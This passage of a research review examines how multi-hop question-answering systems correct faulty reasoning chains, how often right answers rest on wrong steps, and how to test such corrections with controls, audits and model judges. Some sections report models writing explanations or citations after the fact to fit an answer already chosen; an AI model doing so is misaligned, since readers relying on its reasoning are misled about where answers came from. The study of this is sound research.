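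Feng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step correctly fixed the false equations in the prompt. Accuracy on questions with false equations rose from 85.64% to 95.11%, or to 95.68% with an added instruction to correct errors. On questions without false equations, accuracy fell from 98.03% to 95.31% without that instruction. Every training example contained an error to fix, so the model may have learned to make corrections even when nothing was wrong.

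Training raised accuracy by 9.5 points on questions with false equations and lowered it by 2.7 points on clean ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 22% of questions contain false equations. The true threshold may be lower, because the test included only questions that the untrained model had already solved once, which excluded any that the model learned to solve through training.

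### What each kind of training teaches

Repairing a chain involves finding the error, supplying the right fact and continuing well from there. The systems divide this work differently.

| System | Finding the error | Supplying the right fact | Continuing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | A separate model learns this | The supplied passages, sometimes through the guidance | No training |
| PRO-Step | The critic learns this, but is absent in use | A new search | The answering model learns this |
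| KG-Reasoner | The answering model learns this | The knowledge graph | The answering model learns this |
| CheckRLM | A separate checker learns this | The checker learns to take it from retrieved passages | No training |
| Feng and colleagues | The answering model learns this | The model's own knowledge | The answering model learns this |

Feng and colleagues' approach suits problems that a model can already solve. For obscure facts, a model that learns to flag its own possible errors still needs a source. If a system retrieves the right passages but misreads them, a trained feedback model or checker is the better choice. If it repeats failed searches or stops after one, training like PRO-Step's addresses the problem more directly. A developer who can't retrain the answering model can still train a separate feedback model, as in SAFE, or, if the reasoning can be edited, a checker like CheckRLM's.

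### From injected errors to a model's own

Inserting errors into correct chains is an easy way to make training data because the location and type of each error are known. But a model trained on this data may learn to spot artificial mistakes and miss its own. The study of synthetic error injection described earlier found this failure even on toy tasks.

The results for SAFE are more encouraging. Its feedback model was tested on errors that the answering models made themselves. Adding the 848 hard cases to the training data raised average accuracy by 2.4 points, so accuracy without them was still about 6 points higher than with no feedback. Much of what the feedback model learned from injected errors therefore seems to carry over to real ones, although some of those 6 points may come from its guidance on what to do next.

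The results may differ because SAFE's feedback model checks another model's step against passages that contain the answer, while a model that corrects itself has to find errors in what it has just written, often without new evidence.

The hard cases added 6.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.6 for Gemma 3 12B and only 0.4 for Qwen2.5 14B, so injected errors seem to have represented some models' mistakes better than others'. Kwon and colleagues attribute the gains to how realistic the hard cases are. Adding 848 more injected errors instead would show how much of the gains came from having more data.

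The math results from Feng and colleagues don't settle the question, because the errors in their tests were planted in the prompt rather than made by the model. PRO-Step and CheckRLM largely avoid the issue by training on text that models wrote while trying to answer questions. For a new system, injected errors are a reasonable starting point, but a developer should then add failures from the system's own logs. In SAFE, logged failures made up about 7% of the training examples but accounted for more than a quarter of the gain.

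## Where invented reasoning survives correction

Replacing wrong sub-answers leaves two problems that are easy to confuse. In the first, the sub-answers are correct but the reasoning connecting them is wrong, as when a model has the right country and year for the *Candida* question but searches for the party in power that year instead of the party founded then. In the second, the final answer is correct but an earlier step is false or unsupported, as when a model credits the play to W. B. Yeats and still names Fine Gael. The first problem usually lowers a system's score, so developers notice it, but they find the second only if they examine the chain, because a correct final answer counts as a success.

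### Correct sub-answers, wrong reasoning

Wang and colleagues wrote that KD-CoT trailed the best systems of 2023 because its reader wasn't accurate enough and because ChatGPT could "still hallucinate reasoning despite our corrections to precise answers". They didn't count how often ChatGPT did this.

Invented reasoning can survive correction in KD-CoT because the outside system can change only the sub-answers. Nothing checks whether the next thought follows from the corrected answer or whether the next sub-question is the right one. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed that later work supervise the sub-questions as well as the sub-answers. They also found that ChatGPT generated further sub-questions when it already had the information it needed. On WebQSP, where most questions are single-hop, the score peaked after the first round of correction. They suggested adding a component that decides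 when to stop.

Models can also misstate a fact in the middle of a reasoning chain even when they can answer a direct question about it correctly. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a large Qwen3 model checked wrong answers from two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and located the hallucinated step in each. It rewrote any false fact as a separate question for the small model that had produced it. The small model answered correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases.

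Sadi and colleagues found almost the opposite, with 2 correct answers out of 111, but they used obscure facts that the models had probably never learned. Hu and colleagues drew their questions from a dataset that they also used for math training. Their figure may be somewhat high, because a clear question from a stronger model can be easier than the step it replaces. Still, a corrected chain can evidently pick up new errors from its own context. This is a reason to put each sub-question in a separate call without the earlier reasoning. It also fits Diehl and Lim's finding that a fresh call could answer correctly after flawed reasoning.

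Retrieved evidence doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether search agents used the passages they had just retrieved. On HotpotQA, the reasoning after a search was faithful to those passages in 56% of cases for Search-R1 and 59% for ReSearch, the best system tested. In the other cases, the agent ignored the evidence, contradicted it or added unsupported claims.

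### MIRAGE: four ways to lose a new fact

*MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how reasoning fails when facts are supplied. It adds facts to a multi-hop system's document store and asks questions that depend on them. Some of these facts contradict what the model learned in training, and others are about things absent from its training data, such as the capital of an invented country. The accompanying benchmark, NEXUS, has 2,639 questions with contradictory facts and 461 with new ones.

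Xu and colleagues call misplaced trust the dominant failure. When a new fact conflicts with the model's memory, the model answers from memory, and when it has no memory of the subject, it makes something up. They give no rate for this failure, though they give rates for three faults in the structure of the chain. In their example, the question is which continent Celine Dion's country of citizenship belongs to, and an edit has moved Canada to Europe, so the correct answer is "Europe".

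| Fault | Share | What the model did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the decomposition | 42.3% | Answered "North America" at once | A template that requires sub-questions |
| Failed to ask the next sub-question | 28.6% | Asked for Dion's country twice, got "singer" both times and gave up | Find a relevant result and restart the next sub-question |
| Gave one answer to different sub-questions | 18.8% | Answered "Canada" for both the country and the continent | Use the second-best search result |

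The shares appear to be percentages of all structural faults. They add up to 89.7%, and the paper doesn't account for the rest.

MIRAGE deals with misplaced trust by first asking the model whether each sub-answer is relevant to its sub-question. If it isn't, the system estimates the probability that the model considers the answer true. If that probability is below 0.5, the model answers again from the retrieved evidence. Otherwise, the system returns to the model's own answer.

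This procedure has two weaknesses. The relevance check should accept the outdated answer, because "North America" is a relevant answer to "Which continent is Canada located in?" And when the check does catch a conflict but the model is confident, the procedure as described would restore the error by returning to the model's memory, which holds the outdated fact on these questions. Any gain on conflicting facts probably comes from cases where the model was unsure and the system used the evidence.

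The results suggest that fixing the chain's structure matters at least as much. The figures are accuracy percentages for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct with one changed fact in the store. PokeMQA is an earlier system for answering questions about changed facts, and MQuAKE-CF-3K is the part of MQuAKE with invented changes.

| System | MQuAKE-CF-3K | NEXUS |
|---|---|---|
| PokeMQA | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| With structural repairs only | 67.9 | 63.6 |
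| With the trust rule only | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| With both | 68.4 | 64.2 |

On MQuAKE, the structural repairs alone produced 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained, although Xu and colleagues describe them as a lightweight supplement. The two kinds of fault probably overlap. A model that skips the decomposition never generates the sub-question of where Canada is, so it doesn't search for the new fact and answers from memory instead. Making it generate the sub-question can fix both faults. This result is the best support so far for the proposal to supervise sub-questions, though the study reports no repeated runs.

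The largest gain was on NEXUS with GPT-4o, from 52.2% to 73.7%. With 100 changed facts in the store, the gain shrank to 2.8 points, from 44.2% to 47.0%. On a corrected version of MQuAKE, GPT-4o scored 54.8% with one changed fact and 24.0% with 100, compared with 36.3% and 21.6% for PokeMQA. All four models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow supplied facts more reliably.

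In one NEXUS case, a question about risk in the Chinese financial system depended on two altered facts. The model accepted both and answered the first two sub-questions correctly, but then wrote an irrelevant statement about Croatia's head of state and gave a wrong final answer. A verifier that checked only those two sub-answers would have found nothing to correct.

A missing sub-question is easier to catch if the system keeps a list of what it still has to find out. Wei and colleagues used such a list in the experiment described earlier. With their second retriever, it reduced wrong answers that lacked a required passage from 383 to 274 per 1,000 questions.

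MIRAGE's results also include right answers reached through wrong steps. On NEXUS with one changed fact, Qwen2-7B got 70.4% of final answers right but only 32.4% of hops. About 60% of the questions have two hops, 30% have three and 10% have four. If every right answer had come from a fully correct chain, at least 60% of all hops would have been correct, so many of the right answers must have come from chains with wrong hops.

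### How often right answers rest on wrong steps

Researchers noticed this problem before language models wrote out their reasoning. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know...*, split 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions each and had people verify the results. They tested DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, three leading systems of the time. When a system answered the full question correctly, it got at least one sub-question wrong in 49.8–60.4% of cases.

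Those figures are based on exact matching, which would reject "1986 to 2013" if the gold answer was "from 1986 to 2013". Under the study's looser matching rule, the rates were 38–49%. The systems wrote no reasoning chains, and the researchers asked the sub-questions separately. A failure therefore means the system couldn't answer a sub-question, not that it used a wrong sub-answer to reach the right result.

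Researchers can judge the written steps of current models directly. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on math, science and HotpotQA questions. Three language models scored each step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and a chain of reasoning counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning. On HotpotQA alone, the average share was 68%.

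The threshold is stricter for short chains, so a long chain can pass with a completely false step in it. One such step in four gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one in five gives exactly 0.8, which passes.

The comparison in *PRO-Step* described earlier also covered three competing systems that search. Their rates of correct answers with a flawed earlier step were 33.3% for Search-R1, 33.0% for StepSearch and 21.6% for ReasonRAG.

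| Study | Systems | What counts as a fault | Share of correct answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Three systems from 2019 | Failing a sub-question asked separately | 50–60%, or 38–49% with looser matching |
| Advani | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters, on HotpotQA | An average step score below 0.8 | 59–84% |
| *PRO-Step* | Five systems that search, mostly with 7 billion parameters | At least one earlier step judged bad | 22–40% |

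The systems in the last row may have lower rates partly because they could look things up. Advani found that giving models the relevant context improved their step scores, most of all on HotpotQA. But the definitions differ too much to compare the rows directly, and language models supplied the step labels in both recent studies. Neither study covers the strongest current models.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) has a test set of 437 reasoning chains from ten models that were given the source documents. Human annotators labeled the steps. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer, as did 51.6% of those for multi-hop questions. By a comparable measure, Gekhman and colleagues found that 32.2% of traces with a false fact ended in the right answer on EntityQuestions.

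These percentages are out of all flawed chains, while those in the table are out of all correct answers. Suppose that 40 of 100 chains are flawed, and that 20 of them reach the correct answer, as do 50 of the 60 clean chains. Then 50% of the flawed chains reach the correct answer, but only 29% of the correct answers (20 of 70) come from flawed chains.

The GRACE figure isn't a general rate either, because Pham and colleagues chose chains on which three model judges had disagreed. They also count any step that uses knowledge from outside the documents as unfaithful. This rule is sensible for a system that has to cite its sources, but it means that some of the unfaithful steps contain no false statement.

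### How a wrong step can lead to a right answer

The simplest way for a model to reach a correct answer despite wrong reasoning is to remember the answer without deriving it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that reasoning helps with factual questions mainly by making stored answers easier to recall. Suppose a model is asked which Manchester club hosted an early concert by the band Oasis. It writes that Oasis formed in 1989, two years too early, and then correctly names the Boardwalk. The answer didn't depend on the date. Writing about the band's early days may have been enough for the model to recall the club's name, whether or not the details were right.

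Some questions can be answered without getting the intermediate step right. In one example from Tang and colleagues, the question is when Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The film is *End of Days*, but when asked for it, the system answered *True Lies*. It still gave the correct year, 1999, which it could have found by looking for a date near the band's name.

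Errors can also cancel out. On the *Candida* question, a model might misread 1968 as 1958 and count 25 committees instead of 35. Since 1958 − 25 is also 1933, it still arrives at Fine Gael. In an example from Advani, a model calculates 15% of 80 by writing 80 × 0.2 = 12. The rate should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but the answer of 12 is correct. The model may have made two errors that happened to cancel, or it may have known the answer and written a calculation to fit.

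A false step may not have influenced the answer. While working on the *Candida* question, a model could remark that Shaw wrote *Pygmalion* in 1902, about ten years too early, and never use the date. Long reasoning gives a model many chances to make such remarks. According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models keep writing at length even when their first step was enough for a correct answer.

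Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the link between the written reasoning and the answer can be very weak. They tested two versions of Search-R1 that had nearly the same accuracy on single-hop questions (48.0% and 48.8%). In the first version, the reasoning was faithful to the retrieved passages in 68.5% of cases, and the answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning in 80.8%. In the second, the figures were 24.1% and 3.2%. An answer can depend on reasoning that doesn't state it, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the second version's reasoning about where its answers came from.

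A model can settle on an answer and then write an explanation that leads to it. Suppose it remembers that Fine Gael is the answer but miscounts the committees as 42, which gives 1926. It might then change the year to 1933 without giving a reason. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) calls a closely related pattern "correct-then-fudge". The researchers asked models to write student reasoning that ended in a given wrong answer. In one case, the model correctly reached 18 and then changed the calculation to get 36. In another, it solved for 10 and then subtracted 6 without justification to get the required 4.

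KD-CoT's example chains may have the same weakness. To create them, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the correct final answer as a hint, along with the intermediate answer if the dataset had one, and asked for the reasoning. A program kept the chains whose output matched the correct answer. People wrote the first few examples, but the paper describes no check on the reasoning in the other chains. For each test question, KD-CoT then used the most similar chain as an example, with the hint removed. ChatGPT could therefore have learned from explanations that started from a known answer.

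A model can also add citations after reaching its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the phrase "right for the wrong reason" for a model that already has an answer and cites a document that matches it. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how weakly citations can depend on evidence. They took four consecutive words from a model's answer, added them to a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again.

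In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the answer stayed the same but the citation moved to the cartoon. This happened for 14.0% of cited claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. These figures measure how easily a few matching words can move a citation, and the share of wrong citations in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

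### Why training on answers alone doesn't help

A model rewarded only for correct answers earns the full reward by any of these routes. Khan and Bhuyan found that three search agents trained this way moved their citations about as often as the model they started from, and one did slightly worse. In *PRO-Step*, 19.8% of the preferred chains were successful but flawed when training examples were chosen by final answer alone. Adding the critic's judgments cut this to 10.7%.

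Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B by rewarding only its answers. Its F1 on multi-hop questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but its average faithfulness across both kinds of task fell from 67.7 to 63.6. When they also rewarded faithful steps, F1 reached 40.1 and faithfulness 74.6. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the answer-only reward lowered faithfulness by 2 points, while the combined reward raised it slightly. Zhou and colleagues also improved faithfulness and accuracy by rewarding search agents for using their evidence. Training can therefore improve reasoning steps and answers together, although it has to reward the steps explicitly.

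### Whether wrong steps matter if the answer is right

There is a reasonable case that wrong intermediate steps often don't matter. Someone who wants only the name of a party loses nothing if the model got the date of *Pygmalion* wrong along the way. A model can also use reasoning as scratch work, trying an idea and then dropping it. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) describes an agent that noticed when its searches had failed, changed the dates or names in its queries and kept going until it found the right evidence, so its answer didn't rest on the failed early steps.

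A system with fewer flawed steps is also not always more accurate. In the *PRO-Step* comparison, ReasonRAG had the lowest rate of flawed steps but answered fewer questions correctly than PRO-Step (430 versus 474).

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan et al., 2026) provides further evidence that many false claims do not affect later steps. The study examined agents that search the web and write reports, using 100 queries chosen because they tended to cause hallucinations. Across six agents, 10–15% of claims were fabricated. In the five agents whose actions the researchers could assess, only 0.2–1.8% of actions built on earlier hallucinated content.

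But that low rate covers only the agents' planned actions. A fabricated claim can go into the report without prompting another search, and a single misdirected search can spoil a whole line of research. Zhan and colleagues name propagation as one of the main causes of failure.

Wrong steps matter when a reader relies on the explanation. A student who asks the *Candida* question may get the right party but come away believing that Yeats wrote the play. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that in law and medicine, a plausible citation that played no part in the answer can lead readers to trust incorrect information. Hiding the reasoning would avoid misleading the student but would also remove the reader's means of checking the answer.

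Wrong intermediate answers also matter if the system reuses them. Kang and Li's DeFT-RAG stores sub-questions with their answers and reuses an answer when a later question needs the same fact. This saves searches and model calls, but it can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. If a system like this stored "Yeats" as the author of *Candida*, its answer to the first question would still be Fine Gael, but its answer to a later question about the author's year of birth would be 1865 instead of 1856. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that errors in research agents often emerge when the agents repeatedly reuse weakly supported claims as evidence. A cache should therefore store only sub-answers that the system has checked individually, because a final answer can be correct even when a step behind it is wrong.

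A small change to the question can also expose the error. The system that confused *End of Days* with *True Lies* could still find the right year for the promotion, but if asked who directed the film, it would probably name James Cameron instead of Peter Hyams. Changing the facts can expose the error too. "North America" is the right answer to the original Celine Dion question, even if the model skips every step, and it becomes wrong only when the edit moves Canada to another continent.

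Tang and colleagues' data contain a rough test of how fragile such answers are. The second sub-question in each pair has the same answer as the full question and already names the bridge entity, so it should be easier. Yet after answering the full question correctly, the three systems failed the sub-question in 14–26% of cases, even with the looser matching rule. These were older systems, and unfamiliar wording may have caused some of the failures. A better test for current models would take questions they answer correctly, sort them by whether the steps were sound, and change one fact in each so that the answer should change. If sound steps matter for reliability, the models should get the new answer right more often where their original steps were sound.

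## Testing whether correction worked

A correction system can raise the final score for reasons that have little to do with its corrections. It uses more computation than the model alone, retrieves passages the model would not have seen, and often gives the model a second attempt. The score can also rise even if the reasoning behind correct answers contains as many faulty steps as before. A test therefore needs control runs to identify the source of any gain, and someone has to check the intermediate steps.

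### Running the comparison

The procedure needs a benchmark with gold sub-answers, such as MuSiQue or Omanic.

1. Choose several hundred test questions, and use different ones to tune prompts and thresholds.
2. Run the model without correction and save every sub-question, sub-answer, search query and passage.
3. Run the corrected system on the same questions. For each overwrite, save the old answer, the new answer, the evidence and the hop.
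4. Run the other four conditions in the table on the same questions.
5. Score the final answers and sub-answers, and count the questions that correction repaired or broke.
6. Check a sample of correct answers step by step, without knowing which system wrote them.

| Compare the corrected system with | How to run it | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The uncorrected model | Same prompts, no checking | The model would have done as well by itself |
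| The external source alone | The retriever and reader answer the full question | The source is better than the model, and the chain adds nothing |
| Ordinary retrieval at equal cost | Search with the original question and spend the rest of the budget on more passages or sampled answers | Extra reading and computation produced the gain |
| Plain regeneration | Cut the chain at each overwritten answer and let the model try again | A second attempt was enough |
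| A different wrong answer | Put a false answer of the same type where the correction went | Any change to the text would have helped |

The last two controls should intervene exactly where the corrected system did. If the system replaced "United Kingdom" with "Ireland" on the *Candida* question, the regeneration run deletes "United Kingdom" and lets the model answer again, while the wrong-answer run replaces it with "France". The result of the wrong-answer run depends on which measure is used. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, a different wrong fact prevented about as many later false claims as the right one, but if the model is using the replacements, wrong ones should lead to clearly lower final accuracy than right ones.

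A comparison at equal compute has to count the tokens that the verifier and reader use, which are easy to leave out. A system with a trained verifier also needs a run in which the verifier works without retrieved evidence, since the verifier may have learned more answers in training than the model did.

Running the uncorrected model twice also helps, because it shows how many answers change through sampling alone. If 30 go from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, many of the "repaired" and "broken" answers in the main comparison will be noise too.

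### Repaired and broken answers

Suppose the uncorrected model answers 280 of 500 questions correctly, and correction repairs 68 answers and breaks 29.

| | Right after correction | Wrong after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Right without correction | 251 | 29 |
| Wrong without correction | 68 | 152 |

The corrected system gets 319 right, so accuracy rises from 56.0% to 63.8%, a net gain of 39 questions or 7.8 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 97 questions whose outcome changed:

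(68 − 29)² ÷ (68 + 29) = 39² ÷ 97 ≈ 15.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If correction were equally likely to repair an answer and to break one, a value of 15.7 or higher would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 12 points.

A system that repaired 39 wrong answers and broke no right ones would have the same net gain and be much safer. Here correction broke about one in ten of the answers that were right, so repairs and breaks should be reported separately, as they were for KD-CoT.

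Comparing sub-answer accuracy before and after correction measures how well the verifier works. At each hop, the tester scores the model's first answer and the answer kept after the check. This comparison can understate the benefit, because a correction at hop 2 may let the model get hop 4 right on its first attempt. Comparing against a run with no correction at any hop captures that indirect benefit. If sub-answers improve but final answers don't, gold-prefix evaluation, which gives the model correct earlier sub-answers, can show whether further correction could have improved the final answers.

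### Scores for the whole chain

*PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer and the final answer match the gold path in order. The paper compared its system with MeLLo on the part of MQuAKE that uses real changes. For each question, the store held only that question's changed fact. The figures are percentages.

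| Model | System | Final answer correct | Every hop correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | MeLLo | 97.7 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | PokeMQA | 75.4 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | MeLLo | 88.1 | 52.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | PokeMQA | 77.0 | 68.1 |

With both models, MeLLo scores higher on final answers and PokeMQA scores higher on hops. Gu and colleagues found that MeLLo solved most questions through shortcuts, and they note that its final accuracy was higher with the weaker model. When the store held only one fact, the model could probably often copy its answer from that fact. When the store held all 96 changes, MeLLo's final accuracy with LLaMA-2-7B fell to 62.6%.

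Hop-wise accuracy marks a valid reasoning route wrong if it differs from the benchmark's, and it scores a skipped step the same as a false one. It also requires sub-answers that a program can extract, and it doesn't measure whether any source supports them.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Answer*, give partial credit instead. Their plan-aligned scoring matches the system's sub-questions to the gold ones by structure and meaning, then computes three scores:

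P = total similarity of the matched sub-questions ÷ number of gold sub-questions

A = total F1 of their answers ÷ number of gold sub-questions

G = 2PA ÷ (P + A)

In one example, the question is how many campuses the Desert Studies Center's parent institution has. The system correctly names California State University, then answers 23, while the gold answer is 12. The gold answer seems to be wrong, since California State University had 23 campuses when HotpotQA was released. The system's two sub-questions have similarities of 0.94 and 0.82 to the gold ones, so P is 0.88. One of its two answers matches, so A is 0.5. G is therefore about 0.64, whereas scoring only the final answer would give zero. Missing steps lower G but extra steps don't, because both sums are divided by the number of gold steps.

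Liu and colleagues tested a system built mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and looked at completely correct answers that came from a correct plan. On questions that compare two things, 41% of these answers in HotpotQA and 49% in 2WikiMultiHopQA had wrong intermediate answers, going by the study's counts. On two-hop bridge questions, only 6–7% did. A system can get both birth dates wrong and still pick the older person, whereas a wrong bridge entity usually leads to a wrong answer. Testers should therefore report the two types separately, because otherwise a different mix of questions could look like a change in reasoning.

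The automatic F1 score can't fully replace human evaluation. For step answers on HotpotQA, F1 averaged 55.8, while human evaluators' scores averaged 68.8. F1 penalizes "McComb" when the gold answer is "McComb, Mississippi", but gives partial credit to "William, Margrave of Baden" when the correct person is Berthold. On MuSiQue, the matching procedure fully aligned only 69% of plans.

Neither method measures whether the sources support what the model wrote. In *How Credible Is an Answer From Retrieval-Augmented LLMs?*, Zhou, Liu and Dou (2025) score correctness and groundedness separately. For correctness, they list two to four key facts per question and use an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, to count how many the answer contains. For groundedness, they check whether the answer cites the needed passages and whether each sentence follows from the passages it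 cites.

Correctness and citation scores can differ widely. Of the open models Zhou and colleagues tested, ChatGLM2-6B had the best correctness score, 55.5 F1, but cited only 2.4% of the needed passages. ChatGPT scored 68.2 and cited 64.6%. Zhou and colleagues also report that key-fact scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 and 0.88, while scores from matching the short answer correlated at 0.54. Those correlations compare average scores for five models, too few to establish that one measure is better. A stronger argument for scoring key facts is that it exposes errors that the short answer alone doesn't show. In one example, a model correctly described two filmmakers as American, then concluded that they had different nationalities.

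### Auditing the correct answers

When a system has no gold paths, someone has to read its chains. A practical way to audit a chain is to start at the final answer and work backward, listing each claim the answer depends on and marking it as supported, unsupported or contradicted by the retrieved evidence. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* describes a similar routine for language models, with separate prompts for listing claims, finding their support and tracing dependencies. The routine excludes claims that the agent abandoned or later corrected.

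It helps to record separately whether each chain contains a faulty step and whether its answer depends on one. A wrong date for *Pygmalion* in the *Candida* chain meets only the first condition, while a wrong number of committees meets both.

In the 500-question example, suppose an audit of 100 correct answers from each system finds that 30 of each contain a faulty step. Applying that rate to all the correct answers gives these estimates:

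| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 280 | 319 |
| Correct, with every step supported | 196 | 223 |
| Correct, with a faulty step | 84 | 96 |

With correction, the final score is 7.8 points higher, but a correct answer is just as likely as before to come with a faulty explanation. This can happen when the repaired answers also contain faulty reasoning, such as an unsupported inference between two corrected sub-answers. Correction still produced about 27 more answers with sound reasoning throughout, so the unchanged rate of faulty explanations doesn't mean that it failed to improve the reasoning steps.

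With 100 answers from each system, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points either way, so the audit could miss a real drop from 30% to 20%. *PRO-Step* could detect its critic's effect, a drop of 13.5 points, because it compared about 450 correct answers per system, drawn from the same 1,500 questions. Reliably detecting a drop from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 answers per system. A tester with less time can read all 68 repaired chains and a sample of the 251 questions that both systems got right, which at least shows what kind of reasoning the repairs produced.

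### Errors of model-based judges

Reading 1,250 chains is impractical for most teams, so they use a language model as the judge. The relabeling of steps for *PRO-Step* showed that judges are more reliable on final answers than on reasoning. Agreement on search steps fell in between (Cohen's κ = 0.52). *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, also found that people and judge models rarely disagreed about whether a task had succeeded, but disagreed more often about whether the evidence supported the result.

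A precise checklist seems to help when a language model is the judge. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), gpt-oss-20b agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 specific criteria (κ = 0.76). The model and the annotators picked the same relevant step 80.7% of the time, so the model was less reliable at locating a fault than at noticing it.

A model judge may also disagree with human raters about final answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human raters on answers from a student policy assistant. Agreement was moderate for groundedness (0.40) and lower for correctness (0.14), where GPT-5.4 scored more generously than the raters. Its average groundedness score was still almost the same as the human one, 1.67 compared with 1.63 out of 2, which shows that similar averages can hide many errors that cancel out.

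Another judge was too strict. In legal question answering, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement with people, but in 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, and in only 0.9% did it do the reverse. It would have put accuracy at 62% when people put it at 72%. If a judge makes errors at the same rates for both systems, they shrink the measured gain:

measured gain = true gain × (s + t − 1)

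Here s is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and t is the share of wrong answers it rejects. For this judge, s is 0.85 and t is 0.97, so a true gain of 7.8 points would appear as about 6.4. The risk of a misleading result is greater if the judge's error rates differ between systems. For example, a judge biased toward the wording of retrieved passages could produce a gain where there is none.

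A judge's small error rate also adds up over a chain. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will flag about 19% of four-step chains in which every step is sound. If the measured share of faulty chains never falls below 20%, the judge's false flags may therefore be the cause.

Labeling instructions should specify whether a valid inference from an earlier false claim counts as a fault. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1, acting as a judge, with a human annotator on geography questions. They agreed on 85.0% of labels, but 51 disagreements concerned a verdict that rested on an earlier false claim, because the model judged the verdict separately from that claim. Counting such inferences as their own category preserves the most information.

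A study should report both raw agreement and κ. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three human annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a reasoning step was present, yet κ was 0.14. The study attributes the low value to how rarely a step was missing. But a low κ is a useful warning in an audit looking for rare faults. If two judges each flag 5 of 100 steps and only one step is flagged by both, they agree on 92% of the steps but have found mostly different faults.

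### Faulty benchmark questions

Some questions have no valid path to the gold answer. Kwon and colleagues looked for these while building SAFE. They had gpt-oss-120b extract facts from each question's gold passages as triples, merge different names for the same thing, and search for a connected path to the gold answer. It found no such path for 3.1% of validation questions in HotpotQA, 7.2% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 14.2% in MuSiQue.

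These rates probably overstate the share of faulty questions, since the pipeline also flagged some sound ones. For example, it rejected a question about which of two directors was older, although the passages gave both birth dates. The real faults also differ in what they affect. One question asks for the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*. The passage calls the director Palestinian, but the gold answer is "Lebanon", and an error like this can distort the final score. Another question asks where the composer Erich Korngold died, but the passages give only the year. This mainly affects a step audit, because a model that knows the right answer can't support it from those passages.

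Wrong gold answers usually make a gain look smaller. If correction adds 10 points on sound questions and nothing on the 14% that are faulty, the measured gain is 8.6. A good correction can also be scored as turning a right answer wrong, as would happen if the verifier replaced "Lebanese" with "Palestinian". Wrong gold answers make the gain look larger if a system draws on the same database entries as the benchmark or, like KD-CoT's verifier, is trained on the benchmark's questions.

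At MuSiQue's rate, about 71 of 500 questions would be flagged, more than the net gain of 39 in the example. The gain may still be real, but this is a good reason to read the 97 questions whose outcome changed. A tester should also report results with and without the flagged questions, and decide which to exclude before seeing any scores. Kwon and colleagues tested SAFE only on questions that passed the filter, so its accuracy isn't comparable with results on the full benchmarks.

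### Signs of trouble

If the verifier overwrites many answers with no net gain, it is usually replacing about as many correct answers with wrong ones as it fixes. The overwrites can also be harmless rewording, such as "Shaw" becoming "George Bernard Shaw". Reading 50 pairs of original and overwritten answers is normally enough to tell which is happening. If the verifier is overwriting correct answers with wrong ones, it needs a higher threshold for overwriting or better evidence.

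If correct replacements do no better than the wrong-answer control, their correctness didn't cause the improvement. If plain regeneration does equally well, the system is probably benefiting from a fresh attempt, which takes less compute without a retriever. If regeneration does worse, the inserted text may be changing how the model continues, regardless of its content. In either case, the tester should check how often the final answer follows from the inserted sub-answer.

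By counting repaired and broken answers by hop, the tester can find late corrections that change nothing. The model's answer may already have been determined before the correction arrived, or it may not depend on the corrected fact. To tell which, the tester can make the same correction earlier in the chain. If the answer then changes, the original correction came too late; if not, the answer probably never depended on that fact.
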